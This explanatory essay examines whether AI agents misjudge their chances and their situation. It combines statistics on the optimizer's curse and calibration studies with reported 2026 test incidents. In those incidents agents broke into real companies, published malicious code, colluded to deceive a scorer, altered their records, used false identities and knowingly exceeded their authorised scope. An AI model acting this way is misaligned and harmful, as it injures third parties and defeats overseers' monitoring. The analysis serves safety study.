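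Kalai and colleagues' work on arbitrary facts gives some reason to think that cleverness alone wouldn't help a system judge a new environment. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. An administrator's choice of folders to watch is a similar kind of fact, and it probably appears in no training text. Their theorem covers models that produce text rather than agents that act, so it doesn't predict how often an agent would be caught. It does show that some errors come from missing information, and better reasoning about the available information won't remove those errors.

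### Choosing the plan that looks best

An agent can be overconfident even when each of its estimates is right on average. Suppose it compares ten plans for moving the records, each of which has a true success probability of 0.5. Its estimates are unbiased, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, so some plans look like 0.4 and others like 0.6. It picks the plan with the highest estimate. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan looks like

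0.5 + 1.54 × 0.1 ≈ 0.65.

The agent expects 15 points more than it gets because it chose the plan it overestimated most. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper.

The ten plans are equally good, so the agent loses nothing by preferring one of them. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate, and that the choice itself may be sensible. The overestimate matters when the agent could also do nothing. Suppose success gains 2 and failure loses 3, so that a plan is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 0.6. Each plan's true chance is 0.5, which makes it worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the agent should attempt none of them. But if the agent estimates the chosen plan's chance at 0.65, the plan seems to be worth 0.25. An agent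 with a single plan would overestimate it enough to act 16 per cent of the time, while an agent with ten plans would find at least one that looks good enough 82 per cent of the time.

Considering more plans makes this worse. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) quotes a textbook calculation in which the disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty. In the example above, the highest estimate would be 0.70 with thirty plans and 0.75 with a hundred. A more capable agent that thinks of more plans therefore tends to overestimate the one it picks by a larger margin, unless its estimates also improve.

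The curse weakens when some plans are better than others, because a good plan can then be chosen without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three plans, again with estimation errors of 0.1. If the plans are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 8.5 points on average. If their true probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the average shortfall is 5.4 points and the agent picks the best plan 73 per cent of the time. At 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the shortfall is 2.1 points and the agent picks the best plan 92 per cent of the time. The original paper gave only 2.2 points for the middle case because of a simulation error, so it overstated how quickly the curse weakens.

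The same problem recurs at each step of a long plan. Gelman considers a decision tree in which a person lands in a situation by chance and then picks the better-looking of two options. If the options are equally good, the chosen one looks better than it is by about 0.56 standard deviations. The error is in the same direction in every situation, so averaging over the situations doesn't cancel it. An agent that values a plan by assuming it will choose well at each later step will overvalue the whole plan.

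The curse also makes an agent more likely to choose the options it understands least. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice among thirty charitable projects. The projects' true effects came from the same distribution, but the estimates for half of them, the "speculative" ones, had errors four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives. On an unfamiliar network, an agent's estimates are probably least accurate for plans that rely on the parts it doesn't know.

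### Correcting for the curse

The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before analysing the plan. If *V* is the estimate and *μ* is that earlier expectation, or prior, the corrected estimate is

*v* = *αV* + (1 − *α*)*μ*, where *α* = 1 / (1 + (*σ*ₑ/*σ*ₜ)²).

Here *σ*ₑ is the spread of the estimation errors and *σ*ₜ is the spread of the plans' true probabilities of success. The ten equal plans don't differ at all, so *α* is 0 and the corrected estimate is 0.5 for every plan. If their true probabilities vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as that of the errors, *α* is 0.5. The best-looking plan then has an average estimate of 0.72, which the correction lowers to 0.61, the rate at which plans chosen this way succeed. In titotal's simulation, the correction multiplied speculative estimates by 0.2 and the others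 by 0.8, and the share of right choices rose from about 30 per cent to 75 per cent.

The correction depends on knowing the prior and both spreads, which are hard to set in a new environment. Suppose that plans worked 70 per cent of the time on the agent's old networks, and it uses 0.7 as its prior on a network where the average is 0.5. The true figure for the best-looking plan is 0.61, but the agent's corrected estimate is 0.71, so the correction does almost nothing. If the agent has the right prior but thinks its errors are half as large as they are, the estimate is 0.67. titotal describes the same difficulty for charities, where nobody directly observes the true effects or the errors, and good data on them tend to exist only where the uncertainty was already small.

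Selection adds less error when the plans have some of their error in common. If half of the variance in the agent's errors is common to all ten plans, selection adds about 11 points instead of 15. But the common error remains. An agent that doesn't know about the midnight lock overrates all its plans, and comparing them with one another won't reveal the mistake.

The curse is a mathematical result, but it is unclear how much of current models' overconfidence it explains. The models Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident even though they judged one task at a time, with no alternatives to select from.

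### Would greater intelligence remove these errors?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos would limit what even a vastly more intelligent system could predict. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. If the uncertainty doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for the same reason, although nobody has settled whether the brain as a whole is chaotic.

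An unpredictable environment can make an agent fail without making it misjudge its chances. A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain in three weeks can still give accurate probabilities, so that it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance. People build roofs to cope with weather they can't predict, and a capable agent could likewise prefer plans that work whatever happens, or correct its course as it goes. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, but add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so the probabilities can't be forecast reliably either.

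*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof that every language model will give false answers to some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone could build a model that never gives a false answer, by combining a database of answers with a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. An agent that followed this policy on a new network would make no mistakes, but it also wouldn't move any records. Anything it attempts beyond what it already knows carries some risk of error.

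Another argument that systems will keep making mistakes is that there is always harder work to take on as they improve, and they learn to do really new things mostly by trying them and failing. This seems right about the hardest tasks a system attempts, but the dangerous actions may be easier for it than those. Mathematicians make mistakes in their hardest proofs, but those mistakes wouldn't help a chimpanzee outwit them. Whether a very capable system would misjudge an attempt to escape human control therefore depends on how hard escaping would be for it.

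Understanding how something works carries over to new settings better than a list of past successes does. Those who expect the mistakes to disappear point to simulation as an example. A simulation of a billion identical molecules needs only one description of a molecule, so a system can fit the simulation to fairly little data and then use it in conditions nobody has observed. But the parts of an office network differ, and the agent couldn't work out from physics that payroll reads the old server on Thursdays, although an agent that knew a lot about offices might think to ask.

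A capable agent could also allow for its own errors. One way to avoid the optimizer's curse that takes little extra work is to estimate the winning plan again from scratch and discard the first estimate. The plan wasn't chosen based on the new estimate, so in the example that estimate averages 0.5 and needs no prior. This works only if the new errors are independent of the old ones, which is hard to achieve when an agent checks its own work with the same knowledge. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, one reader hoped that a superintelligence would have less trouble judging its own state of knowledge. Another expected the problem to be about as serious as it is for people, because the universe is always more complex than any model of it and a mind probably can't fully model itself.

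There is little evidence from current models that self-assessment improves automatically with capability. In Barkan and colleagues' experiments, only the Claude family became less overconfident as its models became more capable. A system could be good enough at other skills to be very useful, or dangerous, while still judging its own abilities poorly. However, overconfidence leaves a long record of failures, and a system that learns well from everything else would probably learn something from them too. Developers also have a commercial reason to fix overconfidence.

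Gathering information is the most promising of these remedies for an agent on an unfamiliar network. The agent can read the backup program's settings, ask the staff what depends on the old server and move one unimportant folder first. An agent with permission to be there can do all this openly, but a misaligned system trying to find out who is watching has a harder time, because the administrator may notice the search.

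## How does this differ from human overconfidence?

People overrate themselves too, but their mistakes may not predict an AI system's. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy point out that psychologists had used "overconfidence" for three separate errors. A student *overestimates* himself if he thinks he answered five questions correctly when he answered three. He *overplaces* himself if he wrongly thinks he beat his classmates. *Overprecision* is too much certainty in any belief, including a student's belief that he failed. The experiments on language models mostly measured overestimation, but they can't fully separate it from overprecision, because a model that overstates the chance that its repair works makes both errors at once.

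### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes, a third of them easy and a third hard, and asked them to estimate their own score after each one. On average, the students underestimated their scores on the easy quizzes (they scored 8.9 and estimated 8.6) and overestimated them on the hard ones (they scored 0.7 and estimated 1.5).

The students' comparisons with other people erred in the opposite direction. Allowing for real differences in score, they overrated themselves relative to others by half a point on the easy quizzes and underrated themselves by 1.4 points on the hard ones. Moore and Healy also cite an experiment in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the plants of the Amazon. Only overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. When students were about 90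 per cent sure that a score lay in some range, they were right 73 per cent of the time.

Vanity isn't needed to explain the effect of difficulty. A student has some expectation *m* of her score before the quiz and a rough impression *y* of it afterwards. Her best estimate lies between them:

estimate = *λm* + (1 − *λ*)*y*,

where the weight *λ* is larger when her impression is vaguer. Suppose she expected a score of 5 and *λ* is 0.2. If she really scored 9, her estimate will average 8.2, and if she scored 1, it will average 1.8. She knows less about her classmates, so for them *λ* might be 0.4, which gives 7.4 and 2.6. If they did exactly as well as she did, she will wrongly think that she beat them on the easy quiz and lost to them on the hard one.

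This is the same kind of averaging that corrects for the optimizer's curse, and it is a good policy overall. But an observer who sorts the quizzes by how hard they turned out to be will find that the student overestimated on the hard ones, even if the student's estimates are perfectly calibrated across all the quizzes. This explanation requires only imperfect information, so it also applies to an agent whose expectations come from easier networks.

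### When overconfidence pays

Evolution may also have favoured overconfidence directly. In a mathematical model that Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published in 2011, two individuals can each claim a prize. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, the fight harms them both, and the stronger one takes the prize. Each claims the prize if he believes he is the stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength exactly.

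Suppose the prize is worth 10, each side loses 2 by fighting, and the rival is certain to fight. Claiming the prize is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 2/10, or 0.2. A man who judges himself accurately stays out of a fight he has a 40 per cent chance of winning, although he would gain 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 on average. A man who overrates himself claims the prize and does better. If the prize is worth only 3, the threshold rises to 0.67, and overconfidence leads him into fights in which he loses more than he gains on average.

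Uncertainty about the rival's strength also matters. If both people could see exactly who was stronger, an overconfident person who was weaker would lose every fight he started. When they can't, an overconfident person sometimes turns out to be the stronger one, and sometimes his rival misjudges him and gives up the prize without a fight.

In this model, overconfidence makes up for a crude decision rule that lets people claim a prize only if they think they are stronger than their rival. Someone with accurate beliefs could do just as well by accepting worse odds when the prize is large, but the rule doesn't allow this. An AI system could learn to accept worse odds without overrating itself, so large prizes would give it a reason to attempt more, but not necessarily to misjudge its chances.

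The biologist Robert Trivers developed another explanation, that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. People who sincerely overrate themselves have nothing to hide, so they don't hesitate or sweat as a liar might. This can help them get a job or an ally, which is sometimes worth more than an accurate view of themselves.

### Which causes carry over to a model?

A language model has no ancestors who fought over food, and nothing suggests that it has an evolved need for status, but some of its training also encourages overconfidence. If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model can gain points by guessing and has none to lose. Raters who prefer confident answers reward a model for sounding sure. Developers may also drop a version that turns down too much work, because customers would choose a competitor's model.

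Models also learn how people talk about confidence. Michael and colleagues found that, 91 per cent of the time, the ordinary chat models they tested rounded their stated confidence to a multiple of 5 per cent, much as people do. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found clearer evidence in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* when they told models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models stated higher confidence when answering as experts, but their accuracy was about the same. Their confidence also varied with the race, sex and age of the character they were playing. Stated confidence therefore doesn't depend only on what the model is able to do.

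The argument from self-deception applies less well to chatbots. People watch one another for signs of doubt, such as the furrowed brow or slow answer that psychologist Danny Oppenheimer mentions in Jason Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university news release. A chatbot's text need not contain any such sign, so training can make it sound certain without changing whatever internal information it has about its chances of success. Using probes, Kale found more of that information in some models' activations than in their stated confidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a model may state an error confidently because it doesn't recognize the error or because training has taught it to please.

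Whether a model believes it can do something or only sounds sure matters for early mistakes. People who have convinced themselves that they can pick a lock will probably try, while a model that only sounds sure may not. Some models produce written reasoning before acting. If developers penalized every sign of doubt in that reasoning, they might recreate the human kind of overconfidence, because a model whose reasoning never mentions a risk may also stop taking the risk into account.

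### People and models at the same game

Few studies give people and models the same task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) did so with a version of Pictionary, where players guess what a drawing shows. After five practice drawings with feedback, 164 people predicted how many of the next twenty they would get right. They then guessed those twenty without being told the answers, and estimated how many they had got right. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played thirty times. The last two columns give the average size of the error, whether too high or too low.

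| | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 |

People, ChatGPT and Gemini were all overconfident before playing the drawing-recognition game, and ChatGPT was overconfident by almost exactly as much as the people. Playing the game made the people's estimates more accurate and the models' estimates less accurate. Gemini recognized fewer than one in twenty drawings but afterwards estimated that it had recognized fourteen in twenty.

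In the experiment, people overestimated their scores by an average of 0.7 drawings before the task and 0.5 after it. On a conference poster about the same experiment, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) report that this fall was not statistically significant. Trent Cash's illustration in Bittel's news release shows a larger improvement: people predict 18 correct answers, get 15 and then estimate 16, which would remove two thirds of the error. After the task, people's estimates did reliably match their own scores more closely, and those who had done badly tended to realize it.

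Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on how the task felt. Recognizing an owl at once feels different from guessing as the clock runs out, and they presume that a model has nothing equivalent. That may be too strong, since the newer models Kale tested usually judged their answers somewhat more accurately after giving them, and Kaddour and colleagues found no general rise in confidence after the work. The Pictionary models date from 2024, when reading drawings was a fairly new ability.

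Even those models matched or beat people on some measures. They could tell their good guesses from their bad ones about as well as people could, with AUROCs of 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini against 0.79 for people, though Gemini's figure is uncertain because Gemini had so few correct answers. When Cash and colleagues asked for predictions of American football results, people were slightly underconfident and ChatGPT was well calibrated. On the Oscars, people overestimated their score by 0.6 categories out of nine, while Gemini's average estimate was exactly right.

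ChatGPT was also overconfident about much the same drawings as the people. Across the twenty words, the correlation between its overconfidence and theirs was 0.91, compared with 0.51 between the two models. A person checking ChatGPT's work at this game would therefore often have been misled by the same drawings. This may not hold for work on a computer network, because sketches, unlike computer networks, are drawn by people for other people to recognize.

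### Do models notice that a task is hard?

People's estimates of their own performance follow difficulty fairly closely, though not closely enough. Xu and colleagues tested whether this is true of three models from 2024: Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They gave each model multiple-choice science questions at high-school, college and expert level, ten at a time. In one version, they asked the model to answer the questions and estimate how many it had got right.

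The models' confidence changed much less with difficulty than people's does. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 88 per cent of high-school biology questions correctly, with a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 11 points. It answered 24 per cent of expert physics questions correctly, with an error of 65 points, so its confidence there must have averaged nearly 90 per cent.

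When Xu and colleagues asked for the estimate in a separate prompt, without any answers, the error in expert physics fell to 17 points. As in the Pictionary game, producing answers seems to have raised the model's confidence. But Claude mostly became less confident about everything, and its error in college biology rose from 8 points to 17. Only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

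The human figures in this comparison come from Moore and Healy's trivia quizzes, because Xu and colleagues couldn't obtain the original questions. The tasks are not very alike. Moore and Healy's students got 7 per cent of the hard questions right, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so they can't have been choosing from a short list. Failure is easier to notice when a person can't name a best-selling album than when a multiple-choice question offers an answer that might be right.

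Michael and colleagues found evidence that insensitivity to difficulty is mostly a feature of older or simpler models. They asked eleven models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true probability from official life tables. On the hardest version of the task, the models' stated confidence averaged 34 per cent, while the true probability was 10 per cent. On the easiest, their stated confidence averaged 81 per cent, while the true probability was 92 per cent. Like humans, the models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

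Michael and colleagues measured this effect by calculating how much overconfidence rises as the task gets harder. A value of 0 means confidence follows difficulty perfectly, and 1 means it doesn't change with difficulty. The six chat models averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17. The same calculation for Moore and Healy's students gives about 0.12, although the students took quite different tests and estimated their scores afterward.

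Reasoning models may therefore respond to visible difficulty about as well as people do. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) notes that studies of model self-knowledge conflict partly because their methods differ. The difficulty of the life-table questions is also easier to see than that of a network with a hidden trap, since guessing within one year is plainly harder than guessing within twenty.

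### What happens after a failure

People don't always learn from failure either. The students in Moore and Healy's study saw the correct answers and their own score after every quiz, but their estimates didn't improve reliably over eighteen rounds. Moore and Healy had expected this. If a student already uses vague information sensibly, more practice at estimating won't make the information less vague.

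But people remember their failures. A technician who once stopped payroll by moving the wrong folder will probably ask about payroll before moving another one, and so will colleagues who heard the story. Many AI agents start each run with the same weights and no record of earlier runs. Some models become more selective about what they attempt after failing within a conversation, but without stored notes or further training, they lose that lesson when the conversation ends. An agent that ruined the birth dates in one office's records could therefore make the same mistake at another office the next day.

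Developers can store notes for later runs or train the model on records of its failures. Training can be delayed, but it updates every copy at once, whereas a technician has to share what she learned with one office at a time. The new version may also have different abilities. A log of the old version's failures could then lead supervisors, or the new version itself, to distrust it with date conversions it now does perfectly and trust it with a task it has become worse at.

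Punishment also affects AI systems differently. A technician who uses a colleague's password may lose her job, so her loss *c* from failure is large even if she cares nothing about the company. An agent that is only trying to finish its task may lose little more than the task itself if its run is ended. It would then have a low attempt threshold and fail often. A misaligned system with long-term aims might regard retraining as the loss of everything, since retraining could change those aims in every later copy. It would have reason to be more cautious than almost any employee.

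### Burglars and conspirators

Much of the hope for early warnings rests on people's knowledge of human wrongdoers, which is real but selective. Burglars do set off alarms, embezzlers buy sports cars, and plotters approach someone who goes to the police. But people hear mostly about the criminals who were clumsy enough to fail, and many burglaries never lead to an arrest.

Even a capable new burglar has probably read little about alarms, so he has to learn from his own attempts. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text, including accounts of how other people got caught, so it can avoid many beginner's mistakes on its first attempt. But it can't learn from that text which folder a particular administrator watches. Where success depends on such local details, the model is as inexperienced as the burglar, and its first attempts are likely to be clumsy too.

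One reason conspiracies fail is that each new member has his own fears and interests, and any one of them can talk. This may apply less to copies of one model, which may have the same aims and so less to gain by informing. But copies won't necessarily cooperate, and one instructed to monitor the others might report them.

People also differ in how much they overrate themselves, so in any large group of thieves a few reckless ones will try something long before the others would, and the police learn from them what to look for. Copies of a model share blind spots, and in the same situation they will tend to all hold back or all act.

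In other respects an AI agent is easier to catch. A company can record every command the agent runs, whereas an employer can't record a person's thoughts and private conversations. Investigators can also put an identical copy in the same situation a hundred times and see how often it uses the password, which they can't do with a human suspect. And unlike a burglar, who may come back with better tools after setting off an alarm, a copy with no memory of the first attempt is likely to make the same mistake again.

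### Would early advanced AIs learn as well as people do?

Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks disagree about whether overconfidence would last long enough to matter. Some expect any system capable of endangering the world to have already corrected its overconfidence. Such a system would have had to succeed at a long series of difficult tasks, choosing priorities and updating on evidence as it went. A general tendency to overrate itself would show up in almost everything it tried, and would be very easy to fix by stating lower probabilities. They find it hard to imagine that a system competent at so much would never learn a lesson most people could learn after a few failures.

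Others reply that the earliest dangerous systems needn't be good at everything. Highly successful people are often not well calibrated, since calibration is only one useful trait among many. Current methods may also produce systems that need far more examples than a person to learn the same thing. Oppenheimer suggests in Bittel's news release that chatbots might judge themselves better after thousands or millions of trials. A system that needs so many examples could be excellent at work it has practised extensively but slow to learn from a handful of failures elsewhere. Its overconfidence could do damage even if it had no hostile aims, for instance if people relied on its assurance that a more powerful successor was safe.

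The sceptics rightly distinguish ignorance about unfamiliar areas from general overconfidence. Lowering every estimate reduces overconfidence but doesn't help a system tell which tasks it can do. General overconfidence will therefore probably shrink as developers train systems on more completed tasks, while errors about rarely attempted actions last longer.

Attempts to escape oversight are among the rarest actions, so a misaligned system would have few failures of its own to learn from. A human thief who tries a locked door can remember that it was locked without telling anyone. A model that keeps no memory between runs can use what it learned in a later run only if a record survives, such as a stored note or a transcript that later enters its training data. Its developers can read that record too, if they know where to look and find it before the model uses it.

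## Have AI systems misjudged their situation or what they could get away with?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. Unlike the programming benchmarks, these tests put agents in novel environments, and the agents left long records of their actions and written reasoning. The sample is narrow, though, because the agents' task was to break into something and the testers had switched off safeguards that normally come with the models.

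An unauthorised act can have three explanations, and the act looks the same to an observer in each case. Suppose the agent on the office network uses a colleague's password to open a locked folder. It may have misjudged what it was allowed to do, for instance because it mistook the network for a replica. It may have known that the folder was off limits and opened it anyway. Or it may never have considered whether it was allowed to open the folder.

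These agents leave the same log entry, but they would react differently to new information. An agent that mistook the network for a replica would stop if it learned the network was real. That information would make no difference to an agent that knew the limits and ignored them. An agent that never thought about the rules might only need a reminder.

### Real companies taken for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to search. But the test machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding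 between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

An unreleased research model came closest to a pure misjudgement. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, treating what it found as part of the exercise. It later stopped because it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and concluded that the company was real, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

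Claude Opus 4.7 didn't stop. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real. In two, it then argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

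Anthropic later says that models kept going after they recognized a real system because of that argument, but its account of the incident mentions the argument in only two of the four runs. The other two runs are consistent with a model that knew it was attacking a real company and continued.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry that it believed was part of the exercise. It needed an email address to open an account there, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways to get money to pay for a phone number before it found an email provider that would give it an address. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems.

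Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that on the real internet this would be an attack, and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognize the authorities that vouched for its secure connections and because the machines' clocks said 2026. The authorities and the date were both genuine, but a model trained on older text may think the correct date is fake.

### How sure should an agent be that nothing is real?

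Anthropic's prompt made it reasonable at first to believe, wrongly, that the environment was simulated. Realistic details did little to correct this belief, because good simulations have them too. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure it is in a simulation, then sees something that is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that it is in a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:2, so it should still be about 98 per cent sure.

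Ten independent clues of that strength would multiply the odds that the setting is real by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the agent should then be 91 per cent sure that it is. An agent that explains away each clue before it looks at the next will never become that confident. Mythos 5 didn't revisit its conclusion, and when automated scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

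Even 98 per cent certainty doesn't justify every action. Let *b* be the value of winning the exercise if the setting is simulated, and *c* the harm done if it is real. By the same reasoning that gives the attempt threshold, the action is worth taking only if

0.98*b* > 0.02*c*,

which means that the harm must be less than 49 times the value of winning. Malicious code on strangers' computers plausibly does more harm than that, measured against one test result. So Mythos 5 probably made two mistakes. It was too sure that the setting was a simulation, and it gave too little weight to what would follow if it was wrong. Anthropic reaches a similar verdict, that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed about its environment.

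### Agents that feared a scorer that didn't exist

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, mostly seem to have known that they were exceeding their task. But they were also wrong about who was checking their work, and the attack would have made much less sense without that mistake.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model it had trained to be highly persistent on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a target program with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Some of the tasks have no solution. OpenAI notes in its technical report on the incident that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

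For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the specified flaw.

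The agents could have submitted those flags and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag another way. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the imaginary scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

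Expecting too much scrutiny gave these agents a reason to do more. They thought they might be able to beat the check they believed in, so they had a reason to break into a company that might hold information about it. In other cases, an agent that expects too much scrutiny might do less, as when it leaves a locked folder alone.

Agents also spread this mistake through the message board. Newcomers read there that the scorer was strict, and other agents sometimes warned them not to even look at the calculated flag, because seeing it would spoil their transcripts. Agents couldn't easily test the belief, because a run ended when the agent submitted an answer. Near the end of their runs, some agents left scripts behind to report on the scoring. One script revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer, but most of these attempts failed.

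Although the agents misunderstood their situation, some of their estimates were sensible. One agent was planning to tamper with the scoring of its own task. It was over 90 per cent sure, correctly, that the calculated flags were right, so it estimated that tampering would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. It put the risk of ruining its task at perhaps more than 20 per cent, and dropped the plan. Other agents, however, inferred a schedule from only a few restarts of their machines and predicted a wave of restarts that didn't come.

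### Did the agents know that the attack was off limits?

The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and found none that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack went on to join it.

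A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks" (the investigators' paraphrase). A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked system, and the agent that proposed it complied. These agents could evidently apply a limit when they took it seriously.

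The attack could look innocent from outside. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", but the agents' written reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues later examined, contradicts this. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who described the agent as somewhat cautious and said that it "wasn't trying to break things". That last claim may be partly right, since the agents were seeking information rather than trying to cause damage.

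Some of the 700 agents may never have thought about the limits. Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for awareness of them, so the share of agents that considered the limits and went ahead anyway is unknown. Almost none of the agents seem to have thought of telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it, and none of them did it. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials.

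The research model's training may explain why a known limit did so little to restrain it. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. If crossing a limit usually earned a reward in training, the model may have learned, correctly for that setting, that it could get away with it, and applied the same lesson when it reached someone else's servers in July.

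OpenAI's summary describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, while Anthropic considers its own three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's description is fair for the research model that stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7.

### Invented identities

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case that is harder to classify. AISI ran seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs and deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

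In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and created several false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

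This agent had clearly considered that somebody might catch it. In its cover-up, it may have deceived the maintainer knowing that this was a real person, or it may have thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, as Mythos 5 thought the scanners were scripted actors in Anthropic's test. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and calls the evidence so far mixed.

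One false belief is documented. In a number of runs where AISI had misconfigured the prompt, the agent wrongly concluded that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the scope in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to limit their activity on the open internet, a point in its technical report that the legal news service Out-Law highlights. For some of the less serious actions, an agent may never have considered whether they were allowed.

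AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12, while Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Most of the difference is probably because AISI's agents had more opportunity. Every AISI agent had an open connection and a hard task, whereas Anthropic reviewed all the runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, even if it never looked for it.

### What the agents expected others to notice

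The Hugging Face agents focused much more on automatic checks than on people. In at least a fifth of the transcripts, the agent showed clear interest in altering the record of its actions, and in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim was always to fool the scorer. The agents also reasoned very often about getting past automatic security checks. They seldom wrote about hiding from humans, and even the strongest examples are fairly weak, such as giving malicious files a bland description.

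When people did notice, some agents settled on harmless explanations despite strong evidence that they had been caught. After Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, one agent blamed its failed access on an expired credential and planned to wait. Another saw an error message, assumed the service was overloaded, and also decided to wait.

In AISI's test, the agent sent its traffic through an anonymity network to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through that network, and an investigation began within minutes. The agent may have been right about GitHub's restrictions, but it had apparently not allowed for AISI monitoring its outgoing traffic.

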